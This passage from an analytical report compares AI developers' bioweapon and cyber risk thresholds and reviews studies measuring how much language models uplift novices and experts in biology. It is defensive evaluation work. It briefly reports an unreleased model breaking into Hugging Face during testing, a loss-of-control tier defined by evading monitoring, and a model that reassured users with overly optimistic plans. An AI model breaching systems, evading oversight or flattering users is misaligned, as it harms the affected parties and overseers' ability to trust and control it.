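The table supports thezvi's objection, because the May wording leaves out a scale gain for experts. Read literally, it also leaves out a frontier-extending gain, because a team could not otherwise have recruited a specialist for work that no specialist can do. But Anthropic also widened the threshold in the revision by lowering the level of harm from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it, so a model that replaces a specialist can now count even if the weapon would not cause an unprecedented catastrophe.

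Omitting frontier-extending gains may matter little for general-purpose models. A model that could take the best specialists beyond their limits could probably also do most of what an ordinary specialist does, so it would cross the threshold anyway. The exception would be a system that surpasses everyone at one narrow task but cannot replace a person. Biological AI models are often like this, and a general-purpose model that operates them could end up with similarly uneven abilities.

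Leaving out scale gains is harder to defend on those grounds, since a model can save experts a lot of time without replacing any of them. The new wording does give assessors a clearer question, because they can ask specialists whether a model's advice could replace their own. Almost any good assistant might "significantly help" a team of experts, so a literal reader of the February version could have concluded that ordinary models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic could have gained this clarity without dropping the other routes by making substitution one of two conditions, either of which would suffice, as OpenAI does at its Critical level.

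The revision's focus on scarce expertise also depends on this being the main barrier, as Anthropic considers it to be at present. If models come to supply the expertise, something else will become the main barrier, and a threshold about expertise will measure less of the remaining risk.

People also disagree more broadly about whether companies should change thresholds at all once models come close to them. According to thezvi, the original purpose of such policies was to agree in advance what a company would do if certain things happened. He accepts that good evidence can justify a more lenient rule, but wants a much higher bar for changes, especially when a decision is pending. He also expects developers to find a way around the rule if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, and to act anyway if a model is obviously dangerous but technically falls short. If he is right,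 the wording of a threshold predicts a company's behaviour less well than it appears to.

### What OpenAI means by a new threat

OpenAI's two capability levels seem to match the distinction between raising novices to expert level and surpassing the best experts. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. The match is only partial, because what is new about a pathway could be the threat, the person who poses it, or the ability behind it.

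OpenAI tracks a type of risk only if, among other criteria, the harm would be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it as described without advanced AI, using tools such as those of 2021. The description includes the scale of the harm, the actor and the cost, so floor-raising and scale gains both qualify. For example, a harm that states have been able to cause for decades is net new if a novice could now cause it, or if it has become much cheaper.

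Condition A of OpenAI's Critical level is met when a model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, such as an agent comparable to those that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention places in its most serious class. The threat must be new, but the model doesn't have to surpass the best experts. A threat may be new only because the few people able to develop it never wanted to. A model that enabled an ordinary expert to develop such a threat would reach the Critical level through expert substitution. A model would also reach that level if it enabled the expert to develop a new threat that was beyond even those few people.

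A model would meet Condition B by completing the whole production of a regulated threat with no human involved. This requires nothing new, since the threat may have been known for a long time, and specialists might still do every part of the work better. The model would be dangerous because it removed the need for specialists, and if it was also easy to use, people with no skill would gain the most. Full autonomy can therefore be an extreme way of raising the floor.

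OpenAI's High level covers novices and known threats, while condition A of its Critical level covers experts and new threats. So neither covers a model that helps experts with known threats, unless the model can also work without the experts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* divides the same range into three tiers. The bottom tier includes models that give minor uplift or lower barriers for experts, along with models that add little to a search engine. The middle tier is defined by novices and known threats.

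Anthropic's thresholds leave a similar gap. One covers help for people with a basic technical background and the other covers novel weapons, so neither covers help for a team with recent PhDs working on a known weapon. A model could fall into this gap if it could replace a rare specialist in work on a known threat but novices could not use the same advice. Many models that help experts this much would probably help novices too, but the medical trial by Bean and colleagues shows that a model's knowledge does not automatically reach an untrained user.

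### Thresholds for cyberattacks

OpenAI's cyber thresholds have no equivalent of the novice. A model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, including by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or automating the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The associated risk is a greater volume of existing kinds of attack, so the threshold describes a gain in scale. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also refers to "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", but a small organisation could consist of beginners or veteran hackers.

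A model could therefore turn thousands of untrained people into competent hackers by coaching them through each step, and it would be unclear whether the model had reached the threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises a related objection, that AI might enormously boost human attackers before it automates anything. The post may read the threshold too strictly, since OpenAI writes that a model might remove bottlenecks "including by" automating operations, which leaves room for other ways. A shortage of skilled people is also a bottleneck, so assessors could count mass coaching. But the wording doesn't require them to measure it, and a test of automation wouldn't detect it.

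A model meets condition A of the Critical level if, with suitable tools and no human intervention, it can find zero-day vulnerabilities of every severity and develop working exploits for them in many well-defended critical systems. No single person could plausibly cover so many systems, but a large, well-funded organisation might. By the test suggested for scale gains, a model that only matched such an organisation would not have extended the frontier. OpenAI sets no human baseline, so a model could meet the condition even if the best human teams found more or better vulnerabilities.

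Condition B comes closer to the frontier because it requires the model to devise and carry out new strategies against well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI explains that new kinds of operation are generally the most serious because they are "unpredictable and scarce". But a strategy can be new without being better than anything a human could have devised, and skilled human attackers also invent new strategies.

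OpenAI's later restatements differ slightly in strictness. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) repeated the original conditions almost word for word, and OpenAI announced in it that it could not rule them out for its forthcoming model Astra. On 1 September, when OpenAI rated Astra Critical, its *Path to Astra* gave a plainer version in which the model works "without a person guiding each step". This is less demanding than working without human intervention, since someone might step in now and then. The plainer version also omits the requirement to cover every level of severity. These changes may only be simplifications for a general audience, but they show how much room for judgement the description leaves.

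Between those two announcements, on 18 August, OpenAI said that it would rewrite the framework itself because the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). One reason was Astra, and another was that an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. The main headings of OpenAI's post from the same day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cover the security of research environments, monitoring and alignment research. These topics concern how to respond to a dangerous model rather than how to define one.

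OpenAI still applied the existing threshold when it rated Astra two weeks later. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, reports that the company was working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. The framework could change how OpenAI justifies continuing to train a model without changing whom the thresholds protect against or what a model must be able to do to reach them.

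Anthropic's policy has thresholds for weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. thezvi calls this omission odd, "even now". He says he understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough by themselves, but thinks a developer has to deal with them in practice. Because it has no cyber threshold, the policy doesn't specify whether Anthropic would be most concerned about novice hackers, small expert groups or attacks beyond human ability.

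### What the law adds

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which supports the EU AI Act. The framework defines cyber and CBRN risks as the risk that a model could significantly lower the barriers to entry for malicious actors or significantly increase the impact they can achieve.

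This definition covers both ways a model can add to risk, and it avoids the gap between OpenAI's thresholds. A model that helped experts do more damage with known weapons would clearly fall under it. But it doesn't isolate frontier-extending gains, because attackers can have a greater impact by doing familiar things more often. When OpenAI turns the definition into tiers, it returns to the descriptions in its *Preparedness Framework*, so the middle biological tier is about novices and the top one is about new threats or full autonomy. OpenAI has not set tiers for harmful manipulation, which covers persuasion.

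The levels of harm differ much more than the tiers do. The *Preparedness Framework* is concerned with harm that kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The legal document includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. A lower harm threshold tends to cover less skilled attackers, since an attack that kills 50 people is generally easier than one that kills thousands. Raising novices to expert level therefore matters more, relative to surpassing the best experts, when the threshold is lower.

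### Where developers do ask for more than human ability

OpenAI uses explicitly superhuman thresholds, but for risks that come from AI systems themselves. The *Preparedness Framework* lists a "superhuman research-scientist agent" as one sign of Critical capability in AI self-improvement. To reach the top tier for loss of control in the legal document, a model must be able to outperform the most expert humans in most complex projects, work autonomously for long periods, and evade monitoring. OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

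Even for automated AI research, Anthropic sets a different kind of threshold. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. The first condition is again about substitution, this time for a whole workforce. The second measures the result of the research, and progress could double whether the model is better than the best researchers or only faster and more numerous.

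It makes sense for weapons thresholds to stop short of superhuman ability, because the companies set them by the harm a model might enable, and people already know how to cause a great deal of harm. Anthropic's figure implies that hundreds of specialists may already have the expertise to help a team develop a new weapon as destructive as COVID-19. If a threshold required a model to surpass all of them, it would take effect only after the model had made their expertise available to anyone who could use it.

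## Do language models bring novices to expert level in biology?

On some written biology tests, novices with a language model have outscored experts who had only the internet. In the largest public laboratory trial, however, having a model made no significant difference to how many novices finished the work. Both studies used models from mid-2025, and newer models no longer make some of the mistakes that held the novices back.

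In 2024, RAND found no significant difference between the attack plans of teams that used a model and those of teams that used only the internet. That same year, OpenAI found that students and experts who used GPT-4 scored slightly better, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026; "LLM" stands for large language model) reports the results of the laboratory trial, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Active Site, a research organisation, recruited 153 adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques and gave them the use of a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Most participants were undergraduates and half were in a biological field, so as a group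 they were probably newer to laboratory work than to biology.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked all the AI tools they knew of, including AI summaries in search results. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group.

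The five tasks together represented the laboratory work of making a virus, and ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid to growing cells and handling DNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They worked alone, chose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from.

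The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four people with models did (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). Two more successes in the model group would have given it the higher rate. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from models cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to models multiplying it by 2.6.

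Hong and colleagues chose the size of their trial on the assumption that 18.8% of people would finish with the internet and 40.4% with models. Subject specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) expected 12% and 27%. The work proved much harder than that, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%). The trial is better evidence against a very large effect, because the researchers could hardly have missed a rise to 40%.

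The trial had no group of experienced scientists, so it cannot show how far the novices were from expert level. Active Site also supplied the laboratory and materials and tested the tasks separately, so a novice who completed all of them would not have shown that they could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project.

Active Site calls completion of the core tasks its "most demanding measure" in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers. Results on the less demanding measures tended to favour the model group. At growing cells, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% to 62.5%) and significant. But the researchers compared several tasks in two sets of participants, which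 made it more likely that at least one difference would look significant by chance.

They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and recorded how many people completed each one. The model group did better at 21 of the 22. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people had to pass the early steps to reach the later ones, so a single early lead can carry over to later steps. In a further analysis that used only the furthest step each person reached, the estimated probability that models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

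Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences in difficulty between tasks and in ability between people. They estimate that, for a typical task of this kind, the success rate with language models is 1.42 times the rate without, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (If the statistical model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range.) If 20 novices in 100 could do such a task with the internet alone, the best estimate with language models would be 28, with a plausible range of 15 to 52. The analysis gives an 85.5% probability that language models help at all. The researchers added this analysis because so few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than one planned in advance.

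Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models came to rate their help lower, while those without them grew more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. This comparison is slightly biased against AI, since participants who favored it could split their votes among several models. But heavy users of the models were not significantly more likely than light users to grow cells successfully.

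### Tests at a computer

The other large study was done on computers ("in silico") rather than in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and programming tasks from eight sets of tests relevant to biosecurity. They defined novices as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, or at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

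Ten of the participants came from subjects such as English and philosophy. They answered the written questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet plus several models. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did a single long task, with or without models. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

The main finding is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, which makes the change in accuracy look larger than it was. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If people get 5% of answers right, the odds are:

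0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.053

Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.219, which correspond to an accuracy of:

0.219 ÷ (1 + 0.219) ≈ 18%

The paper itself reports that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. This effect is large, but novices with models still got more than four in five answers wrong on average.

Some of the tests have unusually strict scoring. Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and a person gets credit only for marking every true statement and no false ones, so even experts get low scores. A random guess succeeds once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten.

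The best known of these is the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions are about solving practical problems in virology experiments. Novices scored 0.051 on it with the internet and 0.277 with models, while experts with the internet but no models scored 0.222. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 0.104 with the internet and 0.413 with models, while experts scored 0.310. On a molecular biology test, experts scored higher, with 0.325 against 0.253 for novices with models. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores.

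Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, writes that years of biological study can sometimes be "approximated in hours" with a language model. This is a fair description of the test answers, but the comparison somewhat favors the novices. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues. They would presumably have done better with the same models. The novices' scores on the written tests also come from only ten people, and some participants in the study had experience testing language models, which a typical novice would not have.

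Models made no clear difference on one long virology task, where novices scored 0.534 with them and 0.582 without. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the main published paper on the subject, and they suspect that the task therefore tested reading rather than literature search. If they are right, part of the benefit on other tasks came from models helping novices find the relevant information. The result is shaky, though, because the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions, and some models refused to answer.

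The models often scored higher alone than in the hands of a novice. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 0.492, almost twice the 0.253 of novices who used models. The synergy ratio proposed by Vaccaro and colleagues is therefore well below 1:

S = 0.253 ÷ 0.492 ≈ 0.5

The novices would have scored about twice as high if they had copied the best model's answers. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a general test on which novices with models scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211. But a few participants had found the questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early.

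### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the gap between 4.16 and 1.42 arises because the first is a ratio of odds and the second is a ratio of success rates. Converted to a ratio of success rates, Zhang and colleagues' estimate is about 3.5, with a range of roughly 2.4 to 5.3. This range barely overlaps the laboratory range of 0.74 to 2.62, so most of the gap is still unexplained. The age of the models cannot explain it, because both studies used the same generation and several of the same models.

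| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Work | Laboratory tasks | Questions and programming tasks |
| Time allowed | 156 hours over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for a task |
| What counts as success | A physical sample that meets a set standard | A correct answer |
| Result without models | 6.6% completed the core tasks | About 5% accuracy |
| Result with models | 5.2% completed the core tasks | Over 17% accuracy |
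| Estimated ratio of success rates | 1.4 for a typical task | About 3.5 |

Chan and colleagues take the two studies together as a sign that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Laboratory work requires manual skill, which a chatbot cannot supply. This explains why so few people finished, but it doesn't fully explain why models made so little difference. Suppose a task requires both a workable plan and manual skill, and models raise the share of novices with a workable plan from 20% to 60%. If half of those with a plan have the skill to carry it out, with or without a model, completion would rise from 10% to 30%, still a threefold improvement. Difficult manual work makes success rarer in both groups, and so makes any effect harder to detect, but it need not reduce the ratio between their completion rates.

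The ratio would shrink if people without models eventually found workable plans too, and eight weeks gave them time to do so. The model group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, and a trial of only a week or two might have recorded that lead as a difference in success rates. Zhang and colleagues' internet group barely improved during the hours it had, so catching up may take days.

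It would also shrink if the models' advice was worse in the laboratory than on tests, and there is good evidence that it was. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of the trial's transcripts and notebooks. The reanalysis focuses on one task in which participants had to make some choices at a computer before starting the physical work. In the original analysis, 56 of the 77 people in the model group were counted as choosing correctly, but only 12 completed the task, so most of the failures appeared to have happened during the physical work.

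But many of the 56 had asked for several alternatives, only some of which were right. When the researchers checked what people had used in their last attempt, only 29 had a plan that could have worked. The success rate at the physical stage was therefore as high as 12 in 29 (41%), instead of 12 in 56 (21%). Some of that difference may arise because people who planned well were also better with their hands. The counts also cover only the model group, so they don't show how often people without models chose correctly. Still, they suggest that wrong advice caused many of the failures that had looked like clumsiness.

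Novices may also have asked poor questions. The medical trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues also found that models did far better alone than when the public used them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way for a beginner to show what has gone wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues report that mid-2025 models handled badly written questions much less well than newer models did.

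Users also need skill in judging when to believe the model. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which makes sense when the model's answers are usually better than the user's. Deferring in the same way would have hurt people's performance in the parts of the laboratory trial where the models were often wrong.

### What a high virology score shows

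In its September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says the model scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts averaged 0.221. The model's score is about 2.6 times the expert average and twice the score of novices who used mid-2025 models.

Beating experts on a test doesn't by itself show that a model would make a novice more capable. OpenAI's o3, an earlier model, had already beaten the experts on the same test before the laboratory trial began. It outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models. Participants in the trial could use o3 as much as they liked, but this did not make them more likely to complete the core tasks.

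The test also leaves out the part a novice finds hardest, which is describing the problem. Specialists wrote the questions, so each one already uses the right terms and includes the relevant details. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly argues that a model's success at finding errors that someone has added to a published laboratory protocol is not direct evidence that it can help a user whose own experiment has failed.

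A score of 0.58 also means that the model made at least one mistake on 42% of the questions, and a novice is less likely than a virologist to notice these mistakes. Some may be minor, since one wrong statement out of ten loses all credit for the question.

If wrong advice was a large part of what held novices back in 2025, the higher-scoring model should help them more, because it gives wrong advice less often. But the score doesn't measure how much more, because no novices took part in the test.

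### Trials by governments and developers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested novices both on paper and in the laboratory. Its published results from the paper tests resemble those of Zhang and colleagues. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares non-experts who wrote laboratory protocols with a model's help to non-experts who had only the internet. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. This figure is also an odds ratio, so it overstates the change in the success rate. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the model group would have, which is 2.7 times the rate. AISI judged feasibility with a ten-point rubric and checked some of the protocols in a laboratory, so the measure is more meaningful than an opinion about whether a plan looks convincing, but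 it doesn't show that the people who wrote the protocols could have carried them out.

AISI's laboratory results are more favorable to the models than Active Site's, but much less detailed. AISI reports that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" (physical laboratory experiments) when they have a model. Some of Active Site's participants succeeded without a model, so AISI's finding shows uplift only if fewer of AISI's novices would have done so. AISI also found that people who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed, whereas Hong and colleagues found no significant link for growing cells. Any such link may reflect persistence, since determined people probably ask more questions and make more attempts.

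Developers have mostly run small trials of planning. Anthropic tested novices with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 in 2025, and Zhang and colleagues report notable uplift in work towards acquiring biological weapons. This was one reason Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier uplift studies as extremely small, with as few as 8 to 10 participants. A sample that small may justify precautions, but it cannot give a reliable estimate of the effect.

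In July 2026, a much larger planning trial by Gupta and colleagues did not find material uplift in biology. They counted uplift as material only if a model helped people both create and revise plans, so their result does not necessarily contradict the large effects that AISI and Zhang and colleagues found on written tasks.

In November 2026, the AI developer Reflection ran a small trial in which novices used either its model Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3, to write a plan involving a known biological threat (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The plans written with Beam scored lower. Reflection wanted to know whether releasing Beam would increase the risk, and the trial is useful evidence about that. It is weak evidence about whether Beam brings novices closer to expert level, because both groups had a capable model and there was no group with only the internet. A series of such comparisons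 would run into the "boiling frog" problem, in which each model adds little risk over the last but the total increase can become large.

### Newer models and the laboratory

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in the 2025 trial, and they conclude that future trials could find greater uplift. Their reasoning is plausible, but it is based on the quality of the models' advice, and nobody yet knows how much of the better advice novices would manage to use.

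The answer depends partly on how much a lack of hands-on experience holds novices back. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience among SecureBio's scientists to argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on inexperience as a barrier. The Active Site trial partly supports this argument. More than half of the participants without models succeeded at growing cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor. But more than 90% of participants in both groups failed to complete the core tasks, even with eight weeks, a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts. SecureBio also contributed to the computer study and the reanalysis, so these three sources are less independent than they may seem.

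A laboratory trial with current models would be the best way to find out whether they bring novices to expert level. Hong and colleagues' results could help with its design, for instance by showing that it should record progress through intermediate steps and allow for a low completion rate. Reflection reports that it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models, but it has not announced results.

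Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift. With that uplift, about a third of novices would finish the core tasks, instead of one in fifteen. The forecasters presumably expected a smaller increase in risk than in novices' success because an attacker also needs materials, a place to work and the intention to cause harm.

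## Do models match or surpass the best specialists in biology?

The strongest language models now do about as well on short computational tasks as the best people tested on them. In open-ended biological research, they still fall short of leading specialists, mainly because they contribute few new ideas and misjudge how well their plans would work. They have also begun to operate biological AI models, and this could help both novices and experts.

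Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the models on 1 September. The two are the same model, but Mythos 5.1 has looser biology safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model had not crossed the company's upper biological threshold, which concerns replacing the scarce specialists a team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

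### How specialists rated the model

Anthropic asked experts in fields such as virology and biological defence to work through harmful scenarios with the model and rate its help on the company's scale from 0 to 4. A 1 means the model is comparable to a junior specialist with a year or two of experience. A 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. A 4, the top score, means its help is comparable to a world-leading expert's.

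The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median rating of 2. Those who had also tested its predecessor, Claude Mythos 5, rated the new model the same or lower. No expert Anthropic has consulted has yet given any model a 4.

A rating of 2 mostly describes a gain in scale, since the expert does familiar work faster. Filling an expert's gaps in neighbouring fields is closer to the help a novice gets, because it lets a specialist in one subject do competent work in another. A model could do both without being able to replace a top specialist.

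The experts also judged the scenarios they had developed with the model to be largely feasible. This is compatible with a median of 2, because an expert who steers the model can supply whatever it lacks. A plan's feasibility may therefore come more from the expert than from the model.

Anthropic ran a similar exercise with its own STEM Fellows, who have scientific training but were not among the outside specialists. The model contributed substantially to their designs, yet raters found the plans only marginally feasible. The fellows also needed their own knowledge to ask questions that produced useful answers. If the model could stand in for a specialist, its usefulness should depend less on how much the user already knows.

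### Generalists against specialists

The best evidence that a model might close the gap between generalists and specialists comes from a planning exercise that Anthropic ran with Frontier Design Group. Five biologists with PhD-level training, two of them specialists in plant disease and three of them general microbiologists, were each paired with someone skilled at using language models. Each team had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. All five teams used the model, and independent experts graded their plans.

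The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall because they noticed technical details that the model's output did not include, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The strongest generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and received the highest score for innovation. Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

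Five teams are too few to support a firm conclusion. If the ranking were random, the two specialist teams would take the top two places one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two teams from five. Even that result, the strongest possible for the specialists, would not have met the usual one-in-twenty standard for statistical significance. The graders' failure to tell the groups apart is therefore weak evidence that the groups were equal.

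Anthropic describes the exercise as a test of whether mixed teams can match world-leading specialists, but the specialists who took part were PhD-level biologists. A generalist who matches them has gone from being a competent generalist to performing like a competent specialist, which is well short of the top of the field.

The exercise also had no teams working without the model, so it did not measure how much generalists and specialists would have differed without it. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought they could not have completed the task without the model. A closer test of whether a model can substitute for expertise would compare generalists who have the model with specialists who do not.

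### Computational tests

Anthropic has a firmer human comparison for a test of biological sequence design, which it runs with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. Participants receive RNA sequences, each with a number from an experimental measurement, but are not told what was measured. They have to predict the numbers for other sequences and then propose new sequences that would score as high as possible. The data are unpublished, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

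Since 2018, Dyno has given the task to 57 people from what Anthropic calls the "leading edge" of the US job market for machine learning in biology. They were told to spend at most two to three hours on it. The model had two hours of computing time and one million tokens (the short pieces of text a language model reads and writes), and made eight separate attempts.

Anthropic's lower benchmark requires a model's average score to be above the 75th percentile of the human scores, and its higher benchmark requires the average to beat the best person. Mythos 5.1 passed the lower benchmark for both prediction and design. For prediction it also passed the 90th percentile, ahead of about 51 of the 57 people, and one of its eight attempts beat the best person. Anthropic concluded that the model matches the top performers in that job market on tasks of this kind, but did not report that it passed the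 higher benchmark for either prediction or design.

This is an improvement on Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that passed the 75th percentile but did not consistently match the 90th, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of that model's evaluations.

The one winning attempt is less impressive than it sounds, because the model had eight chances. Suppose that the model were no better than a typical participant, so that each of the 65 results (57 from people and 8 from the model) was equally likely to be the highest. One of the model's attempts would still come first with probability:

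8 ÷ 65 ≈ 12%

Mythos 5.1 is clearly better than a typical participant, so its chance of winning at least once was even higher. Extra attempts are an advantage if the user can tell which one is best, but in biology that may require a laboratory measurement.

The human scores also have limits. The best of 57 people is unlikely to be the best in the field, and those who took the test several years ago had older software. Participants had only two or three hours for a problem that a leading specialist might study for months. The test is good evidence that the model can match strong professionals at a narrow task when both have little time, but it doesn't show which would do better over a whole project.

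In a longer version of the test, Anthropic gave each model 24 hours and eight scored reports of earlier attempts by Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, whereas earlier models had improved little or not at all at predicting the full set of sequences. No people took this version. Still, learning from earlier results is a large part of real research, and the standard test barely measures it.

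The second test concerns the protein shell, or capsid, of a harmless virus used in gene therapy. The model receives 1,000 unpublished variants of the shell and estimates how likely each one is to assemble properly. Anthropic has no human scores for this test, so the test cannot show whether the model matches specialists. The company instead compares the model with a public AI model for proteins, used in the simplest way.

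Mythos 5.1 beat the basic setting of that biological model by reasoning alone, with no specialised tool or training examples. A specialist might get better results from the biological model, and Anthropic describes the task as the simplest version of a much harder prediction problem. Even so, the result does not fit Sandbrink's distinction, in which language models widen access and design tools raise the ceiling of capability, because here a general language model did a design tool's kind of work.

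### The weaknesses that decided the matter

Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on four weaknesses it considered disqualifying. The first two had also counted against Mythos 5, and the other two emerged in the new round of expert testing.

- The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It was good at recombining and extending published work, but tended to arrive at the same design however people prompted it.
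- Its strategic judgement was poor. It built on whatever framing the user supplied, offered overly optimistic plans, and reassured users about obstacles until they challenged it.
- It occasionally misrepresented what published studies had found, although it almost never invented a citation.
- It was badly calibrated. Some of its confident figures turned out to be guesses, and some of its plans ignored limits on space and staff that the user had specified.

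Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. This is a strong argument against expert substitution, because the model has not replaced the specialist if a team still needs one to check its work. The argument is weaker for a team that already includes good scientists, who may catch most of the errors themselves. Anthropic responds that some of the mistakes take significant expertise to notice.

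thezvi is not persuaded that poor strategic judgement limits the danger so much. In his post on the company's August risk report, he objects to the idea that this weakness would stop an attacker from getting much out of a single conversation. An attacker might have only one or a few obstacles left, and what they lack might be a specific piece of knowledge rather than a strategy. A model could then make a large difference despite being a poor strategist. This is a good objection when the missing piece is something the model knows. It has less force when the missing piece is the judgement of a person who has spent decades on similar problems, which is the kind of scarcity that Anthropic's threshold describes.

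New ideas matter most for surpassing the best specialists, since a model that only recombines published work is unlikely to take them further than they could go alone. Models do sometimes produce new ideas in biology. OpenAI reports that GPT-5, a much older model, introduced a novel mechanism that made a routine laboratory procedure 79 times more efficient. This shows that a language model can contribute more than a summary of the literature. It doesn't show that GPT-5 surpassed the best specialists, because the size of the improvement depends on how good the original method was and how hard anyone had tried to improve it.

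GPT-5 worked over several rounds of experiments, so it could learn which of its ideas had failed, whereas the teams in the 16-hour planning exercise worked on paper. A model that seems unoriginal in such an exercise might do better if it could learn from experimental results, and tests without experiments would not measure that improvement.

Results from other fields also suggest that the weakness is not a general inability to make discoveries. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which followed in November, solved two open problems in black hole physics during testing, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Biology may lag behind partly because a biological idea usually needs an experiment to test it, while a theoretical argument can be checked on paper.

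Anthropic found that better prompting and software reduced some of the weaknesses, but that the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained. It suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in the version its experts tested, an earlier one without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and says this modestly lowers its confidence. It also says that getting the most scientific help out of a model is still difficult and error-prone, even for well-practiced researchers. The ratings may therefore understate what the model could do for people who learn to use it better.

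### How firm is the conclusion?

Outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of the threshold, but criticised how Anthropic reached that conclusion. Their first complaint was that the conclusion depends so heavily on the opinions of a few people. The human-run evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three rated the model's help in chemistry.

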